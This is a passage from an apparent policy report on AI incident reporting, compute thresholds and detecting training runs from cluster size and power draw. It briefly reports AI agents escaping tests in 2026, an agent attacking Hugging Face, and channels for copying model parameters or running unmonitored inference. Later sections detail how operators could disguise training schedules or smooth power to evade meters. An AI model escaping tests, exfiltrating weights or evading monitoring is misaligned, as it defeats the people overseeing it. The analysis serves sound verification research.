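The federal practices seem to leave hardware readings out too. The Vanguard USA's long summary, *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, covers restrictions on network access, planted decoys that reveal when an agent has gone out of bounds, tests of the monitoring software, and shutdown policies. Neither it nor the summary in National Law Review mentions power draw, chip activity or cluster size. The closest item is a warning about channels through which an agent could copy a model's parameters or run unmonitored inference. Such inference uses chips, so a company might find it by comparing chip-hours with its list of approved jobs.

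A separate NIST report, on a workshop held in May 2026, uses "telemetry" in another sense. Participants recommended "reasoning-layer telemetry", according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*, which would record what happens inside an AI system as it reasons and acts. Ordinary security monitoring may miss this. Such records would probably have been more useful in the Hugging Face case than any reading of a chip's power or temperature.

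Two clauses in the state laws leave a little room for using compute data, though neither mentions meters or chips. California's technology department must recommend updates to the definitions of covered models and developers every year, starting by 1 January 2027. It must consider how far parties other than the developer can verify who is covered. Outside measurement of compute would be an obvious way to verify this, but it would determine who has to report, not when. In New York, the office that runs the RAISE Act may consider additional reporting requirements if they would help safety and transparency.

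### Detection asymmetry

Gomez and colleagues call the problem underlying these laws "detection asymmetry". They argue that for most kinds of AI incident, almost nobody but the developer can see the danger before it does harm, and the developer has the least incentive to report it.

Under SB 53, a developer's duty to report the theft of a model's parameters depends on whether the theft leads to death or injury, which the developer is badly placed to find out. If somebody used the stolen model to plan an attack, the developer might see the copying in its logs, but any deaths would happen somewhere else, perhaps months later, and the police investigating them would have no reason to think of the theft.

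Their evidence comes from a paper exercise. They wrote eight criteria for deciding when an incident needs an international response and applied them to ten incidents. Under the criteria, five incidents needed escalation, two needed an alert, and three were discarded. They acknowledge that other assessors might have judged some cases differently. Because they were testing their own criteria, the exercise can't show how often the existing laws miss incidents. Their case against the laws rests mainly on a reading of the definitions, which is probably enough to support it.

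One proposal is that some events should require escalation before anyone has confirmed harm. This would apply if there is little time to intervene, severe and irreversible harm is likely without action, and no single party can see both the danger and its results. The precedent is the World Health Organization's rule that countries must report even a single case of smallpox. A compute trigger would also work without confirmed harm, but it is harder to justify on these grounds because an unexplained rise in power draw, unlike a case of smallpox, usually isn't an emergency.

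Outsiders can sometimes detect AI agents that attack other people's computers. Hugging Face detected its own intruder, and Transluce found traces of OpenAI's agents in public records. The claim that developers have almost all the visibility is therefore too strong for these attacks. It fits secret training and stolen parameters much better, because there may be no victim with a log to check.

Mandatory reporting doesn't fully solve the problem either, because a developer that must report whatever it discovers has a reason not to look very hard. A regulator-owned power meter would avoid this for the dangers it can detect, because its readings don't pass through the developer.

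### Remedies that don't need a meter

GovAI makes seven recommendations for closing the gaps, none of which mentions hardware measurement. Two would extend developers' reporting duties to near misses and to incidents that models cause during training, evaluation and internal use. Together these would probably have covered the takeover of OpenAI's internal service that came before the attack on Hugging Face.

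Compute data would add little to reports of near misses, since an agent that almost escapes from an authorised test uses its chips normally. It could be more useful for reporting on models used internally. A developer can train a model and use it within the company for months before any customer sees it, and a large undeclared training run might show up in power readings during that time.

GovAI also wants rules on what data developers must preserve, and compute records could be valuable data to keep. If a test used 10,000 chip-hours but the transcripts the company gave investigators accounted for only 6,000, the investigators would know to ask about the rest. A meter reading held by the regulator would be especially useful because the company could not alter it afterwards. Investigators would still need the transcripts, because compute records would not show what an agent wrote or why it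 acted.

The brief recommends independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses. GovAI points out that the EU rules don't require an outside investigation, and that the voluntary ones so far have been too limited to answer some important questions. Among the states, Illinois comes closest to requiring one, with compulsory yearly audits of large developers from 2028. But the law ties the audit to its section on safety frameworks, and the reporting duty is in another section. An auditor would examine a company's stated process for identifying incidents and whether the company follows it. The law doesn't expressly require the auditor to look for incidents that the company failed to report. An unexplained compute reading could give an investigator a reason to look for them.

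The recommendations also include better attribution of agents, but compute records are a poor tool for this. If a website finds a strange agent in its logs, learning that a particular developer's chips were busy at the time would help very little, because they nearly always are. An identifier attached to the agent's requests would be far more useful.

The brief proposes that developers plan how to fix failures and share the lessons across the industry, with someone checking that the fixes are made. A job log could show that a company had shut down a faulty model, but not that a retrained model behaves better.

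Finally, GovAI suggests pilot "safe harbour" schemes, which would encourage companies to report early and candidly by giving them some legal protection. Companies might want that protection because, as Hoefer explains, a frank account of what failed, and of what engineers knew at the time, is as useful to a plaintiff or prosecutor as to a safety researcher. A compute trigger could make the offer more attractive, since a company that expects the regulator to see an odd reading anyway has less to gain by keeping quiet. If an agent misbehaves while its chips run normally, the regulator would see no odd reading, so the offer of protection would have to persuade the company by itself.

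## What does cluster size tell a regulator?

A cluster's size shows how much computing its operator could do, but not what the operator does with the cluster. The US government has used cluster size as a reporting trigger once, in Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023 and President Trump revoked in January 2025.

Executive Order 14110, available on GovInfo, used powers from the Defense Production Act to require anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a "potential large-scale computing cluster" to report its existence, location and total computing power. Until the Department of Commerce wrote its own definition, a set of machines counted as a cluster if they were in a single data centre, were all linked, directly or through one another, by networking faster than 100 gigabits per second, and could in theory perform 10^20 operations per second for training AI.

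This requirement was closer to a compute trigger than the thresholds in today's state laws, because getting the hardware was enough to create a duty to report, even if nobody had decided that something had gone wrong. But buying chips is ordinary business, so the reports would have shown the government where the large clusters were without giving it any particular reason to worry about them.

The order also covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or 10^23 if the training data were mainly biological sequences. It required Commerce to propose a rule under which American cloud companies would report foreign customers who trained very large models on their machines. Under that rule, the report would have come from the owner of the hardware rather than the developer.

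In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a detailed version in the Federal Register (2024). Companies that had acquired a large cluster, or planned to within six months, would notify the department every quarter and then have 30 days to answer its questions. Commerce estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded its thresholds. The proposal raised the network speed to 300 gigabits per second and dropped the condition that the machines share a building. It seems never to have become final. An order in the Federal Register (2025) directed officials to review everything the government had done under the revoked order.

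The compute figures still in force measure the total work that goes into one model, not the size of the cluster. The European Commission's *Article 51*, the current text of that part of the AI Act, sets the figure at 10^25 operations. A model above it is presumed to have "high impact capabilities", and the Commission can also designate models below it. California's figure is ten times as high, at 10^26. A cluster of any size can reach either total if it runs for long enough.

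### From operations to chips and megawatts

NVIDIA's data sheet for the H100 lists 1,979 trillion 16-bit operations per second. That figure assumes sparsity, a shortcut in which the chip skips some multiplications by zero, and most training doesn't use it. Without sparsity the rate is half that, or about 10^15, so a cluster needs about 100,000 H100s to reach 10^20 operations per second.

At 40% of its peak, such a cluster performs 4 × 10^19 operations per second. It reaches 10^26 operations in 2.5 million seconds, or 29 days, and the European figure of 10^25 in just under three days. Well-tuned training runs typically achieve 35% to 50% of peak, so reaching 10^26 would take between 23 and 33 days.

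The power draw of 100,000 H100s depends on what you include. The chips alone draw up to 700 watts each, or 70 megawatts in total. The illustrative values that Kimpson and colleagues use for a board and its overhead give 110 megawatts. Epoch AI, a research group, describes in its *Methodology* how it estimates the size of AI data centres from outside. It multiplies the chips' power by 1.74 to cover the rest of the computing equipment when it has no data sheet for the server, then by 1.2 to 1.4 for cooling and other losses at peak. That gives 146 to 171 megawatts for the whole site. The usual round figure of 100 megawatts is therefore reasonable for the computers but rather low for the electricity connection.

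All these numbers change with a newer chip. NVIDIA lists its Rubin chip at 4 × 10^15 operations per second in 16-bit training, 17.5 × 10^15 in 8-bit and 35 × 10^15 in 4-bit, all without sparsity. NVIDIA fits 40,000 of these chips into a 100-megawatt site.

| Chip and number format | Chips needed for 10^20 operations per second | Approximate power |
|---|---|---|
| H100, 16-bit | 101,000 | 100 MW |
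| H100, 8-bit | 50,500 | 50 MW |
| Rubin, 16-bit | 25,000 | 62.5 MW |
| Rubin, 8-bit | 5,700 | 14 MW |
| Rubin, 4-bit | 2,900 | 7 MW |

The H100 rows are based on one kilowatt per chip and the Rubin rows on 2.5 kilowatts, so the comparison is rough. Even so, the number of chips in a cluster at the 2023 threshold has fallen from 100,000 to a few thousand. At 72 chips per rack, the cluster in the last row fills 40 racks.

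The order did not specify a number format. A cluster of 10,000 Rubin chips can perform 4 × 10^19 operations per second in 16-bit, well under the threshold, but 1.75 × 10^20 in 8-bit, well over it. The 2024 proposal removed one source of confusion by excluding sparsity, but it did not specify a format either. A regulator reading "theoretical maximum" strictly would use the fastest format that works for training. Epoch AI believes that most frontier training now uses 8-bit numbers, so regulators writing a threshold today would need at least to specify whether it applies to 8-bit operations.

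### How outsiders can measure a cluster

Sales records are a good place to start tracing AI chips, because so few companies make the parts. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) examines which ways of enforcing an international AI agreement would still work as the amount of compute needed to break it falls. Koopmanschap and Barten note that one Taiwanese company, TSMC, dominates the advanced packaging these chips need, and that only three firms make their high-bandwidth memory. Of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide, 15.7 million were linked to their owners through public information. They think further work could trace many of the rest, leaving around a million unaccounted for. If those were all H100s, they would be enough for ten clusters at the 2023 threshold.

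Export records can also show which country a chip went to, but neither kind of record necessarily shows which building it is in. A regulator with the power to demand cloud contracts could use them to see who rents the machines and how many. Outsiders mostly can't see these contracts, and Epoch AI notes that developers' arrangements for renting particular data centres are often secret.

Satellite images can help find the building. Epoch AI looks for cooling equipment, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation. It then counts the cooling units, measures their fans, and uses a statistical model based on hundreds of commercial products to estimate how many megawatts of heat they remove. From that it estimates the power available to the computers, and then the number of chips. It usually has to infer the type of chip from what the owner was buying at the time.

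For one Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, the method estimated a capacity of 210.5 megawatts from seven cooling towers with two fans each, almost exactly what a permit document implied. It worked less well in other cases. At Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, the researchers mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers, so their first estimate was 1.5 gigawatts, which was unrealistic for a building of its size. Amazon's standard buildings can hold tens of thousands of chips but have no obvious fans outside. Overall, Epoch AI expects its estimate of computing power demand to be within a factor of 1.4 of the truth 80% of the time.

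Epoch AI's coverage has also improved quickly. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an earlier count in which it had located 15% of the world's frontier AI chips. By 3 December 2026 it estimated its coverage at 46% of global AI computing capacity, with a 90% interval of 30% to 79%. A regulator could not simply copy the work, since the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* points out that the published method doesn't explain in detail how to analyse the images.

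### What is visible at 10,000 chips

A site with 10,000 H100s must remove about 10 megawatts of heat. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, the site would fit in about 2,000 square metres and need an array of cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers. Only 3% of American commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, so the equipment looks out of place on a building that size. A site with 1,000 chips can use air-cooled chillers like those on hospitals and supermarkets. A hundred chips fit in a 12-metre shipping container cooled by ordinary air-conditioning units outside.

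The main test of this used a satellite-image classifier that Joshua Clymer built in 2025. The classifier recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their cut-off rests on this single analysis, which included only four sites below 10 megawatts. An intelligence agency could probably do better than the classifier.

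Electricity records would give the regulator a list of candidates, most of them of no interest to it. A utility can easily see a 10-megawatt load that stays flat day and night, but many customers have one. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of between 335 and 1,325 data centres above that size worldwide, which is probably an undercount. There are also at least 137 cryptocurrency mines in the United States, along with smelters, paper mills, chemical plants and big hospitals. An operator could stay off the list by generating power on site.

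All these methods detect heat or electricity, so as chips improve, a site can gain computing power without becoming easier to detect. Ten megawatts can now run about 4,000 Rubin chips, which can do the work of some 35,000 H100s in 8-bit training. In the 4-bit format, a cluster at the 2023 threshold needs only 7 megawatts, which is below the size at which the classifier worked.

Deliberate concealment makes cluster size harder to establish. Koopmanschap and Barten think nobody could rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, although a site at the top of that range would be hard to hide. Baker and colleagues treat satellite images as a supplement to stronger evidence, and they treat finding hidden chips as a separate task from checking known data centres.

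### What size cannot show

A regulator can learn little about how a cluster is used from even an accurate estimate of its size. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* puts the site at 199,000 H100-equivalents (the number of H100s that would match its 8-bit performance), about four times the 2023 threshold, with 237 megawatts of electrical power for computing. The entry lists Google DeepMind as the user but marks this as "speculative". Researchers who can't be sure which part of the company uses the site also can't tell whether it was training a model there on a given day.

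A regulator also cannot detect a failure from cluster size. None of the agents that broke out of tests in 2026 is known to have changed the number of chips in a data centre.

Cluster size also doesn't show how long a training run lasts. At 40% of peak, 29,000 H100s would reach 10^26 operations in 100 days. A developer could therefore train a model that California regulates on less than a third of the hardware that would have triggered reporting under the executive order. The order had a separate rule for models, but a cluster threshold alone would miss developers who train for longer on smaller clusters.

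Work split across sites is even harder to capture by cluster size. Under the 2023 definition, neither of two buildings in different towns with 60,000 H100s each would have counted as a large cluster. The 2024 proposal would have counted them as one cluster if the link between them was faster than 300 gigabits per second. An operator could still have stayed outside the rule by using a slower link and a training method that needs less communication.

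A regulator could instead add up all the chips that a company controls, wherever they are. This would make splitting pointless for any company that owned its chips openly. But satellite images don't show who controls the chips in a building, so the regulator would have to rely on purchase records and rental contracts, and find out who was behind any shell company that signed them.

### Why the thresholds erode

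Researchers add to the problem of better hardware by finding ways to get the same ability from less computing. Suppose, for illustration, that they cut the requirement by a factor of three each year. A model that needed 10^26 operations in 2023 would then need about 4 × 10^24 in 2026, which is below even the European threshold.

LexisNexis' *EU AI Act systemic-risk designations* (2025) made this complaint about the European figure as early as February 2025, citing efficiency gains, distillation (training a small model on a larger one's outputs) and reinforcement learning. The laws partly address reinforcement learning. California's law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), explicitly counts it. In the EU, recital 111 of the Act, quoted by Mishcon de Reya, counts all computation meant to improve a model before its release, including fine-tuning and generating synthetic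 training data.

The total compute used to train a model is harder to check than to count. Much of reinforcement learning is inference, which separate copies of the model can do in separate buildings. An outsider adding up the total would have to know which inference was for training and which was for customers.

The training thresholds of 10^25 and 10^26 operations don't count inference after a model's release, however heavy. An operator can often get better answers from a finished model by letting it reason for longer or by running many copies. NVIDIA says that agent systems use up to 15 times as many tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads and writes) as traditional AI applications. A cluster-size limit in operations per second is based on capacity, so it also covers a cluster that only runs finished models.

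A fixed threshold also comes to cover clusters that nobody had in mind when it was set. A Japanese national project plans a cluster of 27,500 Rubin chips for "physical AI" (robots and similar machines), which would exceed 10^20 operations per second even at 16-bit precision. In 2024 the Commerce Department expected at most 15 companies to exceed its thresholds. Cheaper computing would have raised that number even if no company had become more dangerous.

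People who want strict international rules disagree widely about where to set the threshold. Of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, only four set one. Those four, all from 2025, would prohibit training above totals that range from 10^24 to 10^27 operations. One would start monitoring at 16 H100s, which is two ordinary servers, too few for any satellite or electricity company to notice.

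The usual defence of a threshold is that it need only be a first filter. A regulator can use it to decide where to look, at low cost and often before training begins, and then examine more closely whether there is a risk. The European law follows this approach. Its figure creates a presumption, and the Commission has to amend the figure when better algorithms or hardware make that necessary. California's yearly review of its definitions has the same purpose.

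This is a good defence of thresholds for deciding which companies must register or publish a safety plan, since including a few harmless clusters creates only some paperwork. It works less well for clusters below the threshold, because a filter is useful only if somebody can find what it was meant to catch. Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden chips to fail first as thresholds come down, while tracking new chips and monitoring known sites would remain more effective.

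### Which changes in size could be triggers

A compute trigger can avoid part of this problem by comparing a site's cluster size with what its operator declared. If an operator declared 5,000 chips and has 8,000, the discrepancy is 3,000 chips however algorithms have changed since. The threshold then determines only which operators must make a declaration.

Undeclared expansion is the most obvious candidate for a trigger, and it is easier to see than absolute size. If a regulator compared a single satellite estimate with each declaration and asked for an explanation whenever the estimate was more than 40% too high, it would query about one honest site in ten after each estimate, given Epoch AI's error rate and assuming that errors fall evenly on both sides. Comparing two images of the same site avoids most of these false alarms, because the regulator can count six new cooling units even if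 it is unsure how many megawatts each one removes. The operator might answer that the new units are spares, or that the old ones were failing in hot weather, and an inspector could check either claim quickly.

Images would not show a chip upgrade inside the building. Epoch AI projects that by the third quarter of 2028 the Omaha site's electricity demand for computing will rise by two thirds, from 237 to 395 megawatts, while its computing capacity grows more than fourfold, to 904,000 H100-equivalents. A rule based only on power or cooling would greatly understate that growth in capacity. Operators would therefore have to declare the type of chip as well as the number, and sellers would have to report deliveries. If a site that had declared only H100s then received 5,000 Rubin chips, the regulator would have reason to question the operator without measuring anything at the site.

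The 2024 proposal is a partial precedent, since it would have made planned growth reportable. A company that unexpectedly acquired a cluster in early January would have had until 15 April to give notice. That timetable is fine for a survey of industry but slow when chips have appeared without explanation, because a cluster at the 2023 threshold could finish three training runs of 10^26 operations in three months.

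Registered chips that go missing would be a more precise trigger. If a regulator's register lists 10,000 serial numbers at a site and an inspector finds only 9,992 of those chips, eight are missing, which no power meter or satellite would have shown. Most missing chips will have ordinary explanations, such as a repair, a resale or a clerical mistake. The count also shows only that the chips disappeared sometime since the last inspection. A rule could let operators report routine replacements in batches and require a prompt explanation for anything else. Eight chips can't train a frontier model, but a thousand such losses across many sites might supply a hidden cluster. Detecting that would require adding up losses across operators, which only the holder of the register could do.

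The discovery of a large undeclared site should also trigger a duty, though it is less clear who should bear it. The regulator may know the site's address but not who runs it. It could first ask the landowner, the electricity supplier or whoever sold the chips, and the electricity supplier is probably the easiest of these to find. The White House's *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* already defines a data centre project as one that requires more than 100 megawatts of new load for AI. The purpose there is to speed up permits, but a rule with a similar definition could require utilities to check that a new customer of that size is on the register before connecting it.

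## What does a site's power draw reveal?

A power meter outside a data centre can probably show that most of the chips inside are training one model together, as long as nothing smooths the power draw before it reaches the meter. It cannot show what the model is for, and other repetitive work can look like training. Most of the evidence comes from simulations by Kimpson and colleagues. The rest comes from electrical engineers, who have measured the power swings from training on real equipment and mostly want to eliminate them.

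### How strong the rhythm is

In synchronous training, all the chips calculate at the same time and then pause together to exchange results, so their power draw rises and falls about once a second. *EasyRider* (2026), a proposal for a new kind of power supply, gives a fall of 80% within milliseconds for an H100 chip. Kimpson and colleagues took their model of training from Ko and Zhu's *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads* (2025), which gives a smaller fall of about 30%, with the chips computing for 55% to 80% of each step. With Kimpson and colleagues' power figures for each chip, a run on 10,000 chips would draw 11 megawatts for roughly 0.7 seconds, then 8.5 megawatts for 0.3 seconds, before repeating the cycle.

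Real recordings show the rhythm too. *Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters* (Choukse, Warrier and colleagues, 2025), from Microsoft, OpenAI and NVIDIA, includes a recording of a large training job in which the swings were concentrated between 0.2 and 3 hertz (Hz, cycles per second). The rhythm also seems to reach the grid. *Which Data-Center Load Models Can Be Trusted?* (Cheerla, 2026) describes a year of recordings by the Virginia utility Dominion that contained a cycle of about 0.4 Hz. The cycle came from the data centres' computing work, though engineers first took it for an instability in the grid.

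Inference can also cause large power swings, but they are irregular because the mix of requests keeps changing. Each request begins with a short burst of heavy computing to process the prompt, and these bursts arrive at random. In many models, different parts handle different kinds of text, so the amount of work also depends on what people ask.

### The simulated data centre

Kimpson and colleagues had no recordings from a real multi-chip site, so they simulated five-minute power traces. In the training version, one large run uses 90% of the site's peak computing power, four small training runs share 5%, and four fine-tuning jobs (short runs that adapt a finished model) share the other 5%. In the innocent version, inference replaces the large run and the small jobs stay. A detector therefore has to pick out the large run's strong rhythm among the weaker rhythms of the small jobs, which is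 harder than distinguishing training from no training at all.

They also deliberately made the inference noisy. This noisy inference puts more power than training does into the frequency range they search, but its strongest frequency stands out from the rest only about a tenth as much as training's does.

The simulated meter takes 20 readings a second, each with a random error of around 0.5%. Kimpson and colleagues set the threshold so that 1% of benign five-minute windows would trigger the alarm.

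### Following a rhythm that drifts

A test that looks for a sharp peak at one frequency in the power draw often misses training runs whose pace drifts. The pace drifts because each step can't finish until the slowest chip does, so one overheating chip or congested network link slows the whole run, for seconds or hours. If the pace changes from 0.9 to 1.0 Hz during the recording, the signal spreads over many frequencies without a clear peak. In the simulations, the better of two such tests detected 98% of runs with no drift, 59% when the pace typically drifted by 0.1 Hz, and 23% when it typically drifted by 0.4 Hz.

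Kimpson and colleagues instead used the Viterbi algorithm, which finds the most plausible path through a noisy sequence. Other researchers had already used it to track engine-like tones in sonar and to search for gravitational waves. The program cuts the five minutes into 36 overlapping frames of 16 seconds. In each frame, it scores 23 frequencies between 0.3 and 1.7 Hz by how far each rises above the typical level. It then looks for the path through the frames with the highest total score, after deducting one point for every step up or down in frequency.

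A small example with invented scores shows how this works:

| Frequency | Frame 1 | Frame 2 | Frame 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.02 Hz | 0 | 0.5 | 4 |
| 0.96 Hz | 1 | 4 | 0.5 |
| 0.90 Hz | 4 | 1 | 0 |

The rhythm starts at 0.90 Hz and speeds up. A test that stays on one row scores at most 5.5 points, on the middle row. The path that climbs one row per frame scores 12 points minus 2 for its two steps, which leaves 10, or 3.3 per frame.

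With 23 frequencies and 36 frames there are about 10^49 possible paths, too many to try one by one, so the program keeps only the best path to each cell in frame 2. A path to the middle cell scores 7 points if it came from 0.90 Hz (4 − 1 + 4), 5 if it stayed level, and 3 if it came from above, so the program drops the last two. It then does the same for frame 3.

Inference also produces high scores, but they are lower and more scattered. If the best score in the next frame is only 1.5 and lies two rows away, the penalty for jumping to it is larger than the gain. In one simulated inference trace, the best path averaged 0.73 points per frame, below the alarm threshold of about 0.91.

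### How well it works

When the operator did not try to hide, the tracker detected every run whose pace drifted by up to 0.4 Hz, and 96% of those that drifted by 1.5 Hz, the largest drift tested. The false-alarm rate was 1% per five-minute window. An idealised test, given the exact statistical pattern of both kinds of trace, detected every run, so a better algorithm could add little here.

The meter can be fairly simple, but it has to take at least two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second. When each reading was averaged over a full second, detection fell to 32%, because the reading covered about one whole cycle and the high and low parts cancelled out.

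A data centre's existing monitoring may still be too slow. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (Ardestani, Piga et al., 2026) describes a 150-megawatt Meta site with 83,000 NVIDIA GB200 chips. Meta's system polls critical power equipment every three seconds at best, and its power controls use seven-second averages. A verifier would have to install its own meter or use the grid's. Cheerla notes that the instruments utilities use to monitor the grid typically report 30 or 60 times a second, which is more than enough.

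### What hiding costs

Kimpson and colleagues then simulated an operator who knows the detection method and the alarm threshold, and rearranges its training schedule to avoid detection. They tested eight kinds of disguise at 46 settings in total. In 43 of the 46, the tracker still detected at least 95% of training windows.

The strongest disguise hid 73% of five-minute windows, but a frontier training run lasts for weeks, so a verifier can accumulate evidence. In the scheme that Kimpson and colleagues tested, a running score starts at 1, and each window multiplies it by more than 1 if it looks like training and by less than 1 if it looks ordinary. The alarm goes off when the score reaches 1,000. A window that looks more like training than all 5,000 ordinary windows in a reference set multiplies the score by 35, so two in a row at the start are enough to set off the alarm. A window that ranks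 in the middle of the reference set multiplies the score by about 0.7.

Among runs that used the strongest disguise, this scheme caught 44% within the first hour and 87% within a day. Nearly all of the remaining 13% would have escaped this test however long it continued. Kimpson and colleagues aimed for a false-alarm rate of 0.1% per run, and 3 of their 2,000 simulated innocent days raised an alarm.

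Accumulating evidence over the day also keeps false alarms to a tolerable number. With a false-alarm rate of 1% per window, an honest site would set off the alarm about three times a day. With a rate of 0.1% per day, and the count restarting each morning, it would do so about once in three years.

The disguise requires extra compute because it interferes with learning. In tests by Kimpson and colleagues on a language model with 30 million parameters, the strongest disguise needed 93% more compute than undisguised training to reach the same result. Another, which hid 55% of windows but was always detected within six hours of observation, needed 267% more. Adjusting the training settings to suit the strongest disguise reduced the extra compute only to 81%.

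With a 93% penalty, a 30-day run would take about 58 days or need almost twice as many chips, which a chip register might reveal. That would probably deter a company in a close race with competitors, but it might not deter a government with spare chips and no other way to train in secret. The penalty could be quite different for a frontier model, which is thousands of times larger than the one in the experiment.

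### False alarms and silent training

An alarm shows that some activity on the site repeats at a steady pace, but that activity may not be AI training. Kimpson and colleagues simulated five loads that don't train a model, including a cycling power controller, a non-AI calculation running in a loop, and inference requests arriving at regular intervals. They gave the detector extra information about the shape of the power trace and tried three decision rules. With each rule, the detector misclassified all five loads as training at least 97% of the time.

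Even better software can't distinguish two jobs with the same power trace from power readings alone. An honest operator could therefore set off the alarm by running a finished model through a long list of test questions in equal batches. The regulator could keep a list of the power patterns that known harmless jobs produce at each site, but the alarm would then miss any other job with a listed pattern.

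Equipment in real data centres does cause oscillations, though not always at a rate that could be mistaken for training. Dominion once recorded an oscillation at about 14.7 Hz, far too fast to look like training. It lasted two hours, and the owner of a data centre confirmed that its backup-power units had caused it.

A site with permission to do some training is harder to monitor. The tracker would also detect the rhythm of a permitted run, so the regulator would have to estimate the run's size, which is difficult to do from energy use.

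Asynchronous training also lacks the rhythm, because chips update the model without waiting for one another, so their power draw doesn't rise and fall together. Choukse and colleagues note that asynchronous training tends to make the model learn less well, which is one reason synchronous training is normal. But they encourage researchers to develop less synchronous methods, because these would strain the grid less. Kimpson and colleagues exclude fully asynchronous training from their claims.

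Very large jobs may be a more immediate problem. Choukse and colleagues say that the power swings can be tens of seconds apart, depending on the size of the job. The tracker searches down to 0.3 Hz, or one cycle every 3.3 seconds, so it could miss an honest frontier run with slower swings. A verifier could search for slower swings by using longer frames, but Kimpson and colleagues haven't measured how well that works.

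Training spread over several sites would probably still produce a rhythm in each site's power draw, as long as the chips there worked in step. But each site's meter would measure only part of the run, which might be small compared with the site's other work. In simulations where training made up half of a site's load, the detector still caught it every time.

All the detection rates depend on how realistic the simulated traces are. The model of training power draw uses published measurements, but Kimpson and colleagues built the inference model themselves and have not compared it with recordings from a real site. The false-alarm rate is therefore the least certain of their figures. To set the threshold for a real site, a regulator would want recordings made while the site was definitely not training, which are hard to get from an operator it doesn't trust. Kimpson and colleagues plan to repeat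 the study with real chips and an external meter.

### The grid's reasons for smoothing

The regular swings in power draw that help a verifier can also damage power equipment. Turbines and long transmission lines have natural frequencies, and a load that swings at one of these frequencies can build up large vibrations. *A Pre-Dispatch Resonance Safety Criterion for AI Training Clusters* (2026) describes a 2019 case in which a 200-megawatt oscillation at a Florida steam turbine reached New England at 50 megawatts and lasted 18 minutes. A large training run could produce swings of that size.

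Some damage has already occurred. Malik interviewed more than three dozen power experts for an August 2026 Bloomberg report. One said that gas turbines at xAI's Colossus site in Memphis had developed cracks and that batteries now help smooth the load there. Batteries used this way have sometimes worn out within months or even weeks.

Some utilities limit how much a site's power draw can swing. According to Cheerla, Southern Company allows swings of at most 10 megawatts at frequencies between 0.1 and 5 Hz, measured in narrow bands. That range includes every frequency at which Kimpson and colleagues search for the training rhythm. By their figures, a run on 10,000 chips swings by about 2.5 megawatts and would need no smoothing. A run on 100,000 chips swings by about 25 megawatts, so its operator would probably have to remove more than half of it.

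A meter could probably still detect runs after that much smoothing. In the simulations, a filter that removed half of the rhythm barely affected the tracker. But operators can smooth the power draw much more than the grid limit requires. With filters that removed 90% or more of the rhythm, centred on 1.0 to 1.2 Hz, the tracker caught only 45% to 63% of runs.

Meta smoothed its power draw with software that has chips run dummy calculations during pauses in training. Ardestani and colleagues report that this eliminated the training pulses and reduced performance by less than 3%. That weakens the argument that hiding training is expensive, since an operator could smooth its power draw with little loss of performance and cite the utility's rules as the reason.

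A verifier may still be able to detect runs despite the smoothing. Kimpson and colleagues simulated a similar kind of filling-in, and the tracker still detected every run. Pulses too small to see on a graph might be regular enough for an algorithm to follow. Running the tracker on power readings from a site like Meta's, with the smoothing on and off, would settle this.

Chip makers are also building in power smoothing. NVIDIA gave its GB200 chips settings that limit how quickly their power draw can change and keep it from falling below a floor. Choukse and colleagues found these settings useful but incomplete. The highest floor is 90% of a chip's rated power, and brief peaks can exceed the rating by 10%, so each chip's draw can still swing by a fifth of its rated power. They also estimated that a 90% floor would raise the job's energy use by 10.5%.

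Batteries and other energy stores waste less energy. They charge during the pauses and discharge while the chips compute, so the site draws almost steady power from the grid. A store large enough to flatten the load would remove the rhythm from the readings of a meter on the grid side of the store. Kimpson and colleagues did not include such a store in their simulations.

### What grid rules already collect

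Grid regulators are beginning to gather some of the information that a compute trigger would need. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes reliability standards for the grid, issued its highest level of alert in May 2026. It had seen large computing sites suddenly cut their power use and significant oscillations develop within seconds, according to its *Large Loads Action Plan Q2 2026 Update* (2026). Utilities also couldn't predict the behaviour of many of these sites. SAN's *Officials issue their highest alert yet on data centers’ electricity demand* reports that existing models were inadequate for 77% of the operating data-centre load that NERC examined.

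In the alert, *Computational Load Modeling, Studies, Instrumentation, Commissioning, Operations, Protection, and Control* (2026), NERC asks grid companies to find out what each site is used for, such as training, inference or cryptocurrency mining, and how quickly its power draw can change. It also asks them to review a site again if its owner converts it to a significantly different use, such as from mining to AI training, and to install recorders that capture how sites behave during disturbances.

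NERC's alert comes close to a compute trigger, with a declared use, a review when the use changes, and a recorder that the grid company can read. But NERC does not ask anyone to check the declared use against the recordings. The alert is meant to prevent blackouts, so the information goes to grid companies, which have no particular interest in whether a training run is allowed. Grid companies had to respond to the alert, but the actions in it are recommendations, so NERC can't fine companies for ignoring them.

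NERC is developing binding standards, but the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) has not yet made any of them enforceable. NERC's board adopted the first on 26 October, as Cheerla reports, and NERC submitted proposals to FERC in November, according to Patel (2026) in *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements*. One of the drafts that NERC (2026) published for comment in August covers disturbance monitoring.

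The draft reliability standards would apply to computing sites of 50 megawatts or more with a high-voltage connection (Walton, 2026, *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption*). They would leave out some powerful clusters, such as the 14-megawatt cluster of Rubin chips that would reach the 2023 executive order's threshold at 8-bit precision.

### Where a meter would have to sit

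A meter at the grid connection is the easiest to install but also the easiest to defeat, because it doesn't measure power the site generates itself. On 22 July 2026, after a single fault on a power line, data centres drawing about 3,800 megawatts in the area served by the American grid operator PJM switched to backup power. On a grid meter, such a switch can look the same as shutting down the computers. The verifier's meters therefore have to sit between the chips and every source of power, including generators and batteries.

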